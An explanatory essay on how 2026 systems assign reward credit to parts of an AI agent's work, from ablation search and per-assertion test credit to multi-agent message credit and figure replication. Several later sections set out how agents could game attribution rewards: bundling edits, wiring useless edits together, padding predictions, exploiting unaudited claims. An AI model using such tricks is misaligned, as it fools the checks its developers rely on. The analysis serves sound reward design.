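An outcome reward gives every part of a successful attempt the same credit, but four systems from 2026 use rewards that distinguish between parts. AblateCell uses its reward only to guide a search for the important components of biology models. The other three use theirs to train language models. One credits each line of a test for the faulty programs it detects, another credits each message in a team of agents, and the third, Faraday, grades attempts to replicate published figures and divides the credit among an agent's steps. None of these rewards depends directly on whether the agent correctly states which part caused a gain, although Faraday's comes close when the figure shows an ablation.

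### AblateCell: choosing the next ablation

*AblateCell* (Xia, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that runs ablations on "virtual cell" models, which predict how a cell's gene activity changes when researchers switch a gene on or off. The agent first reproduces a published model by installing the software, fixing errors and rerunning the original training and evaluation. It then proposes components to remove or modify, makes each change in a separate copy of the code, retrains the model and records the score.

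Each ablation receives this reward:

reward = |score of full system − score after ablation| − λ × cost

The cost is in GPU-hours, and λ is 0.01. Apart from the cost and the absolute value, this is the leave-one-out effect.

No model trains on the reward. The agent uses it in a bandit rule, a method of dividing a limited number of tries among options whose payoffs are unknown. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slot machine.) Each option, or arm, is a family of ablations of one component. Untried arms come first, starting with those that the agent's background knowledge marks as promising. After that, the agent picks the arm with the highest value of

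average reward + β × √(ln(T + 1) / n)

where T is the number of ablations so far and n is the number on that arm. Suppose that β is 2 and the agent has run 20 ablations. An arm with an average reward of 5 from eight runs gets 5 + 1.23 = 6.23, while an arm with an average of 4 from two runs gets 4 + 2.47 = 6.47. The agent picks the second arm because it knows less about it. β shrinks as the search goes on, which moves the agent from little-tested arms towards those with high rewards.

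### What AblateCell's success rates measure

Xia and colleagues tested the agent on the code of three models, CPA, GEARS and BioLORD. Its end-to-end success rate was 88.9 percent, which they calculated by multiplying its success rates for reproduction and ablation. Six human experts, with two hours per task and no outside documentation, reached 59.0 percent. Two general coding agents, RepoMaster and Mini-SWE-Agent, reached 33.3 and 9.7 percent. Success means finishing a task without human help, so these rates are weak evidence of whether the ablations were informative.

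The second headline figure, 93.3 percent, is the accuracy in finding critical components. A component is critical if ablating it changes the model's main score by at least 5 percent. Three experts per model ranked the components using the ablation results and their own knowledge of the field. Accuracy is the share of the experts' top five that also appear in the agent's top five, so 93.3 percent is 14 of the 15 components across the three models. A set of simple rules found 40.0 percent, and random selection found 13.3 percent. The comparison has no score for humans working alone, but pairs of experts agreed on 82.7 percent of the top five on average.

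Random selection did worse than chance would predict. The three models have 12, 15 and 9 candidate components, so five random picks from each list would find about 44 percent of the right ones on average. The actual figure was probably lower because more than half of the random proposals did not target a meaningful component. An ablation of AblateCell itself gives a fairer comparison. When Xia's team replaced the bandit rule with random choice and kept everything else the same, accuracy fell from 93.3 to 53.3 percent, while the rate of finished work hardly changed.

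The 5 percent threshold is also less strict than it sounds. Xia and colleagues name the correlation between predicted and true gene activity as their main score. Only one of the 18 components in their results passes the threshold by that measure, and seven pass by mean squared error. Either way, some of the experts' 15 "critical" components probably have small effects.

The reported rewards raise a more serious question, because they do not follow the size of the effects:

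| Model and component | Largest change in error after ablation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| GEARS: network that processes perturbations | +89.7% | 6.70 |
| GEARS: step that combines perturbations | −4.9% | 7.58 |
| CPA: combined internal representation | +30.4% | 4.92 |
| CPA: adversarial discriminator | −2.9% | 5.72 |
| BioLORD: representation of unknown attributes | +63.1% | 5.25 |
| BioLORD: classification module | −0.05% | 6.50 |

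In each model, a component with a small effect has a higher average reward than the component with the largest effect. The formula can't produce these averages, because a reward can never exceed the change in score. The step that combines perturbations changed the error by at most 4.9 percent, but its average reward was 7.58. Changes in correlation are even smaller, all below 0.1. The agent must have rescaled the rewards or used a different formula, so the 93.3 percent is not clear evidence that the printed reward works.

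### A reward for breaking the model

If the agent did use the formula as printed, its reward would be highest for removals that break the model, and these are not always informative. Xia and colleagues describe the goal as reducing uncertainty about which components matter most. Deleting a network's output layer would ruin the score and earn a very high reward, although the result is predictable. Repeating the same ablation would earn about the same reward and reveal even less.

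Ablations that change nothing get the lowest reward, yet they are often the ones that refute a claim. If a paper credits its gain to a GAN and removing the GAN leaves the score unchanged, that result is the most important in the study, but its reward is zero minus the cost of the run. CPA is a milder, real example. Removing its adversarial discriminator, a classifier that the main network trains against, slightly improved the predictions. A developer would want to know this, but under the formula the ablation earns only about a tenth as much as breaking the internal representation.

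The absolute value also gives a harmful component the same reward as a helpful one with an equally large effect. This is reasonable in a search for influential parts, because the developer can read the direction from the results. But the reward doesn't depend on what the agent writes about those results, so an agent that ran the right ablations and then credited the wrong component would get the same reward as one that credited the right component.

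### Crediting each line of a test

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, give credit to much smaller parts and use that credit in training. Their agent fixes bugs in software projects. For each bug, it writes a patch and a test made up of assertions, which are lines that each check one fact about the program, such as whether a function returns 3 for a certain input. The test is meant to check whether the patch works, but agents often write tests that their own wrong patches pass.

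To measure whether a test can detect errors, the training system creates eight variants of the agent's patch, some with fixed rules, such as shifting a boundary by one, and others with a separate language model. It keeps the variants that fail the project's own tests, which the agent can't see, and adds wrong patches from the agent's other attempts at the same bug. It then records which assertions fail on each faulty program, without counting a crash as a detection.

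Each faulty program has a weight ω that depends on the kind of fault, and the assertions that detect it share this weight equally:

credit of an assertion = sum of ω/κ over the faulty programs it detects

Here κ is the number of assertions that detect the same program. Finally, the system divides each credit by the test's total, so that the credits sum to 1.

Take an invented test with three assertions and four faulty programs, each with a weight of 1:

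| Assertion | Programs it detects | Leave-one-out effect | Add-one effect | Credit before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2 |
| Q | 2, 3 | 0 | 2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 |
| R | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The last column contains the Shapley values if the score of a set of assertions is the total weight of the programs it detects. When assertions are added to the test one at a time, the first to detect a program adds that program's whole weight, ω, to the score, and later ones add nothing for that program. Each of the κ assertions that detect the program comes first among them in 1/κ of the orders, so its average contribution for that program is ω/κ.

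Shapley values normally require a score for every subset, but here the training system can calculate them from the results of running each assertion separately on each faulty program. Assertions do not affect one another, and a test detects a faulty program if any one of its assertions does, so the separate results determine the score of every subset. After training, the median test has 11 assertions, so eight faulty programs require 88 checks instead of runs with 2,048 subsets. Each assertion has to run separately because a test normally stops at its first failure. This method does not work for components that interact, like those in the classifier example.

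### Shuffling the credit

Mohsin and colleagues add the assertion credit to a broader reward for the whole attempt. A correct patch is worth 3 points. The agent can earn up to 1.5 more if its test detects faulty programs, and smaller rewards for good working habits, such as reproducing the bug before editing. The weights ensure that a correct patch always scores higher than an incorrect one. The agent makes six attempts at each bug, and as in the ScaleRL recipe, an attempt's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the rewards of the other five.

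The assertion credit then changes how much of that advantage each part of the text receives. If the advantage is positive, and the patch is correct or the test detected every faulty program, the tokens in each assertion get a bonus:

advantage of a token = A + β × A × credit of its assertion

A is the advantage of the whole attempt, and β sets the size of the bonus. Training therefore strengthens the assertions that detected faults more than it strengthens the rest of the test.

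The team tested this part of the reward with a good set of replacements. All the runs started from the same model and used the same bugs and training budget. In the table, precision is the share of patches accepted by the agent's test that really are correct:

| Reward | Bugs fixed at first attempt | Precision of the test |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Correct patches only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
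| Adding a score for the whole test | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| Adding credit for each assertion | 43.0% | 41.7% |
| Same, with equal credit for every assertion | 41.5% | 38.0% |
| Same, with the credits shuffled among assertions | 40.0% | 31.5% |

The shuffled version gives out the same total credit but to the wrong assertions. Its precision is 10 points lower than with correct credit and 7 points lower than with no assertion credit. Misplaced credit seems to harm precision, while equal credit makes little difference to it. Removing the credit would not have shown this, because the change in the total bonus could have explained the result.

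The effect on fixing bugs is less certain. The evaluation used 270 bugs, so the 3-point difference between correct and shuffled credit is about eight bugs, and the 1.5-point difference between correct and equal credit is about four. The table of these comparisons has no error bars.

An assertion also loses no credit for rejecting a correct patch, so one that always fails would get full credit for detecting faulty programs. The reward for the whole attempt subtracts 0.25 if the test rejects a correct patch, and Mohsin's team argue that this stops such tests from looking useful. The penalty seems too small for that. At the stated weights, a test that always fails earns 1 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 1.25 points alongside a correct patch, while a test that accepts the correct patch and detects seven of eight faulty programs earns 0.875. During training, however, the tests did not move toward always failing,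 and the share of correct repairs they accepted rose from 72 to 80 percent. In a separate comparison on correct alternatives to the standard fix, a version of the credit that also penalises false rejections raised acceptance from 78 to 84 percent.

Faulty programs made by the training system are also easier to detect than real mistakes. The trained tests rejected 91 percent of the variants made with familiar rules but 74 percent of wrong patches written by other systems. An assertion's credit therefore depends on which faults are used to measure it.

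### Difference rewards and COMA

Agents in a team react to one another, unlike assertions. Suppose one language model writes a plan, a second uses it to solve a math problem, and the only reward depends on the final answer. To train both models, a developer needs to know how much each message contributed.

Researchers studied this problem long before language models. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, discuss two earlier methods that compare what an agent did with what it could have done. Wolpert and Tumer's difference rewards, from 2001, replace one agent's action with a fixed default:

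credit = team's reward − team's reward with the agent's action replaced by the default

Replacing an agent's action with a default is a form of ablation, and the credit the agent receives depends on the chosen default. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which compares the estimated value of an agent's action with the average value of all the actions it might have taken, weighted by their probabilities, while keeping the other agents' actions fixed.

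Suppose an agent has three equally likely actions, which would give its team 2, 5 or 8 points, and it chooses the last one. COMA subtracts the average over the three actions, so the agent's credit is 8 − 5 = 3. A difference reward subtracts the score for a default action, so the credit is 6 if the default is the first action and 3 if it is the second.

Both methods depend on what would have happened after a different action. A team of robots can't easily return to an earlier moment and try again, so COMA trains a critic, a network that predicts the reward. When the actions are a language model's messages, there are too many for COMA's average to cover them all.

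### Why deleting an agent shifts the credit

An alternative is to delete an agent's message and see how the team does without it. CCPO, another training method from 2026, does this by giving the next agent an empty message. Chen and colleagues argue that this measures the wrong thing, because the next agent then receives an input it would rarely see in normal use.

Their first proposition has two parts. The first concerns the total variation distance between the next agent's normal inputs and its inputs after the deletion. This distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. When the next agent reads the message word for word,

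distance ≥ 1 − probability that the deleted agent would have sent an empty message

If an agent sends an empty message 1 percent of the time, the distance is at least 0.99. The second part limits the resulting bias in the credit:

|bias| ≤ (highest expected reward − lowest expected reward) × distance

The highest and lowest values here are taken over the inputs the next agent could receive. More runs do not reduce the bias, because it comes from the change in inputs, not from noise.

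The proposition shows that the change in inputs is large, but it gives only an upper limit on the bias. An agent that ignores the plan and solves the problem by itself would do equally well with an empty plan, so the bias would be zero.

An invented example shows what the bias does when it exists. Suppose the planner writes two plans equally often. The solver succeeds 80 percent of the time with the first plan, 60 percent with the second and 30 percent with an empty one:

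| Plan | Credit by deletion | Credit compared with the planner's average |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80 − 30 = 50 | 80 − 70 = +10 |
| Second | 60 − 30 = 30 | 60 − 70 = −10 |

Deletion adds the same 40 points to both credits. Chen and colleagues point out that it still ranks the plans correctly. But it makes the worse plan look valuable, and it would distort a comparison between the planner and another agent. The problem may be milder for training, because in the simplest policy-gradient methods, adding the same number to the credit of every possible message leaves the average update unchanged and affects only its noise.

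The 40 points are also a valid measure of how much this solver depends on receiving a plan, but they do not show how well a team would do if its developer had trained the solver to work alone. In this respect, deleting a message is like switching off a layer in a trained network instead of retraining without it.

### Running the alternative

Chen's team propose an alternative, C3, which replaces the message with another that the same agent might have written. This is possible because a team of language models, unlike a team of robots, can often return to an earlier moment. C3 restores the conversation up to the chosen message, samples several alternatives and lets the rest of the team finish the task several times after each. The credit of a message is its average reward minus the average reward of the other alternatives. If one of two plans leads to three correct answers out of four and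 the other leads to one, their credits are +0.5 and −0.5.

This works only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, which is what the paper's title means. If a web page the agent read has since changed, restoring the conversation does not recreate the agent's original situation. Developers therefore have to save search and tool results, or draw them again from the same distribution.

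The credits are unbiased, but a single estimate is noisy. In training, the team used two plans with four continuations each. If every continuation has a 50 percent chance of success, the standard error of a plan's credit is about 0.35, so a difference as large as the one in the last example could easily be due to chance. This noise is tolerable because training averages over many problems.

With four alternatives and four continuations each, C3's ranking of the messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a separate ranking based on 16 continuations. A critic trained on the same data reached 0.29. Two separate rankings based on 16 continuations had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the highest correlation that could be expected.

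The rankings were much less reliable for larger teams. When the researchers split the continuations in half and ranked the alternative opening messages using each half, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 for a team of two and 0.01 for a chain of ten. The noise grew somewhat, but the main reason was that the first message in the long chain hardly affected the final answer, which left little difference between the alternatives to rank.

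Chen's team also used C3's credits to train a planner and a solver, both based on a model with 4 billion parameters. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the pair trained with C3 scored 82.8 percent over five seeds. A method that gives every message the same credit scored 74.5 percent, and one that uses a critic scored 69.3 percent. On easier problems, C3 was no better than equal credit. When the models could write longer answers, C3's average gain over the untrained pair was 2.3 points, compared with 1.2 for the critic, but each method had only one training run.

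The results support running alternatives over predicting their value or sharing the credit equally. They do not show that the bias from deletion makes training worse, because the comparison did not include a team trained with credit by deletion.

### Faraday: learning to replicate figures

All three credits are for parts that a program can remove or replace automatically. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on a broader research task, where a language model has to judge the result. The agent, Faraday, is a 27-billion-parameter model that plans experiments and directs a larger coding agent to help carry them out.

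For each task, Faraday receives a paper with one results figure blacked out. It has an hour and one seventh of a GPU to run the experiment, usually at a smaller scale, and redraw the figure. There are 310 tasks from 100 papers. Faraday trained on the 242 tasks from machine learning papers, and the team kept the 68 from papers on AI for science as a test.

A language model writes a separate rubric, or marking guide, for each task without seeing the missing figure. A coding agent then uses the rubric to grade the attempt. It can inspect and rerun the code, and it gives a mark from 0 to 1 for each of five qualities:

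- how closely the new figure matches the original
- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether the agent worked honestly

The reward is the average of the five marks, averaged again over three gradings to reduce noise.

The grader also assigns each of Faraday's turns a weight based on its estimate of how much the turn contributed. The weights are scaled to average 1 per token, then multiplied by the advantage during training. For example, if one turn has 100 tokens and another has 300, weights of 2 and 2/3 give each turn half the credit. Falck and colleagues report that this helped keep training stable. But the weights are only a language model's estimates. Nobody removes a turn or tries another in its place, as C3 does with messages, so a turn that sounded important could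 receive credit for a result it did not affect.

### Faraday's gains and the reliability of the grader

After training, Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73 percent of the machine learning tasks and 60 percent of the science tasks. The science result is better evidence because Faraday had trained on the machine learning tasks. Its average score on the science tasks was 6 percent higher than Claude's and 8 percent higher than GPT-5.5's. The coding agent that Faraday directed was also based on GPT-5.5, so Faraday's own contribution was deciding what to ask for and when to reject the result. Rewriting the instructions for GPT-5.5 through 24 rounds of automatic improvement closed little of the gap between it and Faraday.

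All these scores come from the same kind of grader that provided the training reward, so its reliability matters. The team asked researchers to rank attempts and measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement was 0.19 between the grader and the researchers, and 0.30 between two researchers. If there were no ties, about 60 and 65 percent of pairs were in the same order. The team had chosen tasks where the rubric grader disagreed with a simpler one, which probably made agreement look worse than it usually is.

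In a second study, researchers preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 cases. Falck's team had selected cases where the grader already gave Faraday a large lead, so the result shows that researchers often agree with the grader in such cases, but not that they prefer Faraday's work in general.

### When the missing figure is an ablation

At least one of the training tasks was an ablation from *The AI Scientist*, a 2024 paper on a system that writes and reviews research papers. The missing figure showed how parts of the reviewing process affected its accuracy. One of these parts is reflection, in which the model checks and revises its own review.

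Faraday followed the paper's method, with five rounds of reflection and a final summary by a simulated senior reviewer. GPT-5.5, working without Faraday, asked for criticism only once and averaged five reviews. Reflection improved accuracy in Faraday's version but barely changed it in the other. The two agents would therefore have reached different conclusions about reflection, possibly because they built it differently. Ablating a badly built component shows only that this version of it does not help.

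On a task like this, the rubric rewards something close to correct attribution. An agent has to build the component, run the system with and without it, and obtain the effect the paper reports. This is stricter than AblateCell's reward, which any large change in the score would satisfy.

But the agent's results are judged against the published figure. If the original gain came from a lucky seed or an untuned baseline, a careful replication might find no effect. An agent that correctly reported this could still score well for testing the right thing, using the budget well and working honestly. But it could score zero for both matching the figure and supporting the claim, and so lose up to two fifths of its reward.

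## How a reward for correct attribution could work, and how it could be gamed

Faraday's reward compared an agent's ablation with a figure someone else had published. No such figure exists when an agent improves a system through its own edits, so an attribution reward would have to check the agent's claims against new experiments. No paper appears to have trained a machine learning research agent this way. The closest example of training with an attribution reward comes from advertising.

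### Planting the cause

Sun, Shi and He (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a language model to explain why an advertising campaign's results had changed. The true cause may never be known in a real campaign, so they built a simulator that first picks a cause, such as stronger competition for the same users, and then generates the data it would produce, mixed with noise and seasonal changes. The model queries the data and names one of twelve causes, including that nothing happened. For some causes, it must also name the affected segment, such as mobile users in the United States.

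Since the simulator planted the cause, a program can compute the reward without a human judge:

reward = 0.65 × graded score + 0.30 × (1 if fully correct) + 0.05 × (1 if readable)

The graded score is zero if the cause is wrong. If the cause is right, the score is at least 0.5 and rises with the overlap between the named segment and the true one. An answer that names the right cause but only one of the segment's two attributes gets a graded score of 0.75, which gives a reward of about 0.54.

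Supervised training on successful examples raised the share of fully correct answers from 15.9 to 63.7 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 75.7 percent. Claude Opus 5, without this training, reached 68.6 percent. The gain from reinforcement learning depended on the bonus for a fully correct answer, since reinforcement learning with only the graded score ended at 59.6 percent, below supervised training alone.

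Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at recognising that nothing had happened. Its accuracy on those cases fell from 76 to 49 percent, though the test had only 20 of them, with five attempts at each. The reward has no extra penalty for inventing a cause, so if the model assigns a 30 percent chance to nothing having happened and a 40 percent chance to one particular cause, naming that cause has the higher expected reward. A research agent with the same habit would credit an edit with a gain that came from noise.

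A developer could plant causes in machine learning systems too. With ten fixed edits and five-minute runs, training all 1,024 combinations once would take 85 GPU-hours, and the developer could reuse the results in many training episodes. But the agent would be explaining someone else's edits, and it might memorise the answers. Checking an agent's account of its own edits requires new runs, and at least four reward designs could use them. The comparison of these designs below relies on reasoning and invented numbers, except where it cites a published result.

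### Requiring an ablation section

The easiest design to implement is a rubric that gives a point for including an ablation section. Developers already train models with rubrics. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model learned to write research plans from rubric scores it assigned itself, and its score rose from 12.0 to 21.7.

Simply requiring an ablation section would mostly produce cosmetic ablations. If the section is worth one point out of ten, an agent gets the point for removing three layers whose usefulness nobody doubts, even if its claim is about the loss function. If the grader reads only the text, the agent can get the point without running the experiments.

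Stricter checks can close some of these loopholes. In *SciencePRM*, a Stanford course project, Ma (2026) rewarded an agent for valid steps in analysing biological data, such as correcting for multiple statistical tests. Many of the checks inspect the data in the agent's running program. An agent can't get credit for a correction just by writing the word "adjust", or for normalising its data by creating a tiny array that it never uses. At the end of training, the agent solved 33 percent of tasks, compared with 21 percent under a reward that checked only whether the code ran properly on real data.

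Ma also replaced the fixed checks with a language model trained to judge each step. Success peaked at 53 percent after 20 training steps and then fell to 36 percent, which Ma attributes to the agent over-optimising the judge's score. Success with an outcome reward peaked at 56 percent, so rewarding valid steps did no better on this measure. On a separate test that graded the quality of the analysis, the agents rewarded for valid steps did better, scoring 52 percent compared with 25 percent.

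Similar checks for ablations could confirm that every row in the table has a log, that each run used the stated seeds, and that the code changed only where the agent said it did. These checks would stop invented results but would not identify missing rows, and the best language model system that Abramovich and Chechik tested found only 45 percent of the ablations it was meant to find.

### Keeping only the edits whose removal hurts

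Another design is a gate that keeps an edit only if removing it lowers the score. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, built such a gate for an agent that develops controllers for simulated spacecraft. The agent searches freely. When it finishes, a separate program measures the noise between seeds, reruns the best configuration with ten new seeds, and resets each edited setting to its default in turn. The gate checks the result but is not used to train the agent.

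On one problem, where the spacecraft had to reach a target, the agent's controller missed by 0.101 metres on average, compared with 4.04 metres for the baseline. Five of the nine edits clearly helped, and the other four seemed to do nothing. But undoing those four together raised the error to 0.192 metres, so Jain and Linares kept them all and concluded that the four matter only in combination.

Their threshold is too coarse to support that conclusion. They measured the noise on the baseline, where the standard deviation was 0.26 metres, and counted an edit as inert if undoing it changed the error by less than half of that (0.13 metres). An edit could therefore more than double the full system's error and still count as inert. Four edits worth 0.023 metres each would explain the whole increase without any interaction. The full system's standard deviation was only 0.007 metres, so measuring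 the noise there would have allowed a much finer test.

The gate worked better on a docking problem, where only two edits passed: more demonstrations and longer training. A controller with just those two edits still met the target on every seed tested.

An agent trained to pass the gate would have an incentive to exploit it, most easily by bundling all its changes into one edit. If one change adds 10 points and the other nine do nothing, removing the whole edit loses 10 points, so all ten changes pass.

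The gate can also throw away useful work. If two duplicate edits would each produce the whole gain of 10 points, removing either one alone changes nothing. A gate that tests each separately and then deletes both loses the entire gain. Deleting one edit and then retesting the other avoids this.

A useless edit can also pass the gate, less obviously, if the agent tunes only the full system and not the version without the edit. The agent might do this without meaning to cheat. Untuned rows in a published ablation table can make a useless component look useful in the same way.

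A verifier can counter these tricks by dividing the code into parts itself and retuning each ablated version. Dividing the code requires judgement about which lines belong together, and some parts can't run alone. Retuning takes more runs and introduces a bias. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 points and the verifier tries three equally good learning rates, the best result will be 0.42 points above the true value on average. The removed edit would look 0.42 points less useful than it is, unless the verifier reruns the chosen rate with a fresh seed.

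### Paying for each edit's effect

A gate has the same result for an edit worth 1 point as for one worth 10. A developer could instead reward the agent with the sum of its edits' leave-one-out effects, but the agent could then multiply its reward by making the edits depend on one another.

Suppose edit X is a new loss function that raises the score from 60 to 70. The agent adds Y, a settings file, and Z, a small helper function, and makes the new loss run only if both are present. Removing any of the three returns the score to 60, so each edit earns 10 points. With twenty edits linked this way, the agent would earn 200 points for a gain of 10.

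Shapley values, which average an edit's effect over every order of adding the edits, keep the total fixed:

| Edits | Leave-one-out effect of each | Sum | Shapley value of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One real edit | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Three edits that work only together | 10 | 30 | 3.33 | 10 |
| Two duplicates | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Y and Z still receive 3.33 points each, even though they do nothing useful. The calculation uses only the scores of the eight possible systems, and those scores would be the same if X, Y and Z were three real parts of one method. To tell the difference, the verifier would have to do more than switch parts off. It would have to rewrite X to run without Y and Z, then test it.

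Because the total is fixed, an agent that made all the edits receives exactly the outcome reward of 10, however the Shapley rewards are divided among them. What it says about the edits therefore doesn't affect its total reward.

Shapley values can change what an agent learns only if they assign credit to particular parts of its output, as Mohsin and colleagues did with the lines of a test, or divide credit among several agents. In the wired example, training would reinforce the text of Y and Z as much as the text of X, and the agent would learn to write unnecessary settings files.

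With several agents, one could earn more by splitting its work into many edits or by copying another agent's work. If one agent writes X, another adds nine edits that X needs in order to run, and the total gain is 10 points, each edit gets 1 point and the second agent collects 9. Counting each agent's work as a single component reduces the second agent's share to 5, which is still half the gain for no useful work. An agent that only duplicates X also gets 5.

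### Scoring predictions

The fourth design pays for what the agent says. Before any checking, the agent predicts how far the score would drop after each removal. A verifier then runs some of the removals and charges for the errors:

reward = gain − λ × average of (predicted drop − measured drop)²

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. Jain and Linares already require their agent to write a numerical prediction of failure before each experiment. The agent uses the prediction to decide when to abandon an idea, but the prediction is not part of any reward.

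Squaring the error makes honesty the best policy for an uncertain agent, because

expected squared error = (prediction − expected drop)² + variance of the measured drop

The prediction affects only the first term, which is zero when the agent states the drop it expects, so exaggerating an edit's importance raises the penalty.

The agent also has a reason to run ablations where they are informative. Suppose its uncertainty about a drop has a standard deviation of 3 points, so its expected squared error is 9 before counting the verifier's noise. With the noise assumed earlier, one comparison between single runs would cut that to about 0.5. If the standard deviation were already half a point, the same comparison would cut the expected squared error only from 0.25 to 0.17, and the computing time would probably be better spent elsewhere.

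Making edits depend on one another earns no extra reward under this design, since the correct prediction for each of X, Y and Z is a drop of 10 and an accurate prediction only avoids a penalty. But an agent can make its predictions look more accurate than they are by adding edits that have no effect. Suppose it makes one real edit, predicts a drop of 6 and is wrong by 4, for a squared error of 16. If it then renames nine variables and correctly predicts a drop of zero for each, its average squared error falls to 1.6.

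Adding up the errors instead of averaging them prevents that trick but encourages agents to bundle all their changes into one edit. An agent that does this needs to predict only the total gain, which it knows from its own runs, so its error is close to zero even if it doesn't know which change worked.

The verifier could instead reward the agent for beating a reference forecast. If the reference predicts a drop of zero for every removal, harmless edits add nothing to the reward, because the reference is right about them too. But this scheme rewards wiring again. The reference has a squared error of 100 on each of X, Y and Z, so an agent that predicts all three drops correctly gets a reward of 300, compared with 100 for X alone.

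A better reference would use the code to identify the three drops as one effect. Language models might do this, but their forecasts vary in accuracy. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), averaged forecasts from three frontier models had about half the error of a specially trained forecaster on training runs from unfamiliar sources, but at least 1.5 times its error on unfamiliar families of runs. An agent rewarded for beating such a reference could learn to make edits whose effects the reference forecasts badly.

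Penalising prediction errors may also discourage an agent from trying new ideas. In the pretraining experiment by Si and colleagues, which used only an outcome reward, ideas based on two simple changes rose from 51 of 128 to 119 of 128. The effects of familiar changes are easy to predict, so a large λ would favour them even more. With λ at 0.1, an error of 4 points on a new idea reduces the reward by 1.6 points, so an idea that could gain 10 points is still well worth trying.

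Predictions about single removals leave out interactions. In the earlier classifier example, an agent that added up the separate drops for A and B would underestimate the drop from removing both by 6 points, a squared error of 36. The verifier should therefore sometimes remove random groups of edits. The agent can't list predictions for all 1,024 possible subsets of ten edits, but it could submit a short program that predicts the drop for any subset. For two duplicates, the program would have to predict no drop for removing either one alone and a 10-point drop for removing both.

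### Choosing what to audit

The verifier has to choose which edits to remove after the agent has committed to its predictions, or the agent will study only the edits that will be tested. Suppose the agent has made ten edits and correctly predicts the drop from removing nine of them, but claims 5 points for the tenth, which does nothing. If the verifier tests two removals at random, it finds the false claim one time in five. The average squared error is 12.5 when it does and zero when it doesn't, so the expected value is 2.5, the same as if it had tested all ten. Reinforcement learning can work with penalties that vary this much because it averages over many attempts, though it may need more attempts.

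Random choice may not be the best use of a small budget. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, faced a similar problem when they trained a model to propose changes to other language models. Running every proposal would have taken too much compute, so a separate language model used past experiments to predict each proposal's gain, and its prediction served as the reward. This substitute for an outcome reward takes little compute and does not depend on attribution.

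Without new experiments, the predictor's accuracy at telling which of two proposals was better fell from 72 to 37 percent during training, which is worse than chance. Training had favoured proposals that the predictor overrated. One was an optimiser change that the predictor expected to help but that did harm. Its share of the proposals for one family of models rose from 30 to 79 percent. In the version with audits, a real test of the change corrected the predictor, and the share fell to 8 percent.

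Lin's team then compared two ways of choosing which proposals to run, with 200 real runs for each. The proposals that the predictor rated highest produced an average real gain of 17.06 thousandths of a bit per byte of text, compared with 10.84 for those chosen at random. By analogy, a verifier of attributions should check most often the claims that receive the most reward.

An auditor can check some claims more often than others without changing the expected penalty if it divides each squared error by the chance of auditing that claim. An error on a claim that it audits a tenth of the time then counts tenfold. Every claim needs some chance of an audit, or the agent could make errors in the unaudited claims without penalty. Very small chances lead to rare but very large penalties, which make training noisy.

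### What checking would cost

Lin and colleagues describe a typical training setup with 100 updates, 32 research situations per update and eight proposals for each, which makes 25,600 proposals. Suppose every proposal contains ten edits and every run uses one GPU. The cost in GPU-hours would be:

| What the verifier runs | Runs per proposal | Total with five-minute runs | Total with day-long runs |
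|---|---|---|---|
| Full system only (outcome reward) | 1 | 2,133 | 614,400 |
| Full system and two random removals | 3 | 6,400 | 1.8 million |
| Full leave-one-out study, three seeds | 33 | 70,400 | 20 million |
| Every combination, one seed | 1,024 | 2.2 million | 629 million |

At the price Lin's team used, about $14 per GPU-hour, testing two random removals per proposal brings the total cost to $91,000 with five-minute runs and $26 million with day-long ones. The outcome reward alone costs nearly $9 million with day-long runs, which is why Lin's team replaced most of their runs with predictions.

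Testing two removals for each proposal triples the number of runs, whatever their length. Auditing only one proposal in ten would add 20 percent more runs. Retuning would require more, because trying three learning rates for each removal takes seven runs per audited proposal instead of three.

In Si's pretraining experiment, each idea ran for 25 minutes on eight GPUs, so a batch of 128 ideas took about 427 GPU-hours. Two audits of every idea would have raised that to 1,280 GPU-hours, which is affordable for a large laboratory but probably not for a university group.

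Developers will be tempted to train the agent on short runs and use it on long ones. The agent might then learn which edits matter in small models, and these can differ from the edits that matter in large ones. Si and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their best ideas would help at larger scale or on other data. An attribution reward computed from five-minute runs would have the same limitation.

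### Correct attribution without understanding

An agent can correctly predict the effect of every removal without knowing why its edits work. For example, if it has already run all eight versions of the three-component classifier, it can look up the results.

A verifier could also test whether the agent knows why a component helped, by asking it to predict results under conditions it has not tried. In the classifier example, the data filter might have helped by discarding either wrong labels or hard questions. On a dataset with no wrong labels, an agent that believes the filter helped by discarding wrong labels should predict no drop from removing it, while one that believes it helped by discarding hard questions should predict a drop of about 3. One run with the filter and one without would show which prediction was closer, although a third explanation might fit the result just as well.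 The squared-error reward could include such questions, but someone has to think of a condition under which the explanations predict different results.

*AgentX* (2026) describes an agent for improving recommender systems and uses a related check to guide the search. The agent states the causal steps by which an edit should work and what should appear in the training logs at each step. A reviewer marks each step as verified, broken or unclear, and the system builds on a gain only if every step is verified.

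One edit added a gate, a part that learns how strongly to pass information on, and would have counted as a success if judged only by the higher score. But the gate's logged output had stayed near zero throughout training because its starting weights had blocked learning, so the mechanism the agent had described was not what raised the score. After a one-line fix, the gate worked, the system's ranking accuracy improved, and every step of the explanation was verified. If the agent had measured the drop in score from removing the gate before predicting it, the prediction would not have exposed this fault.

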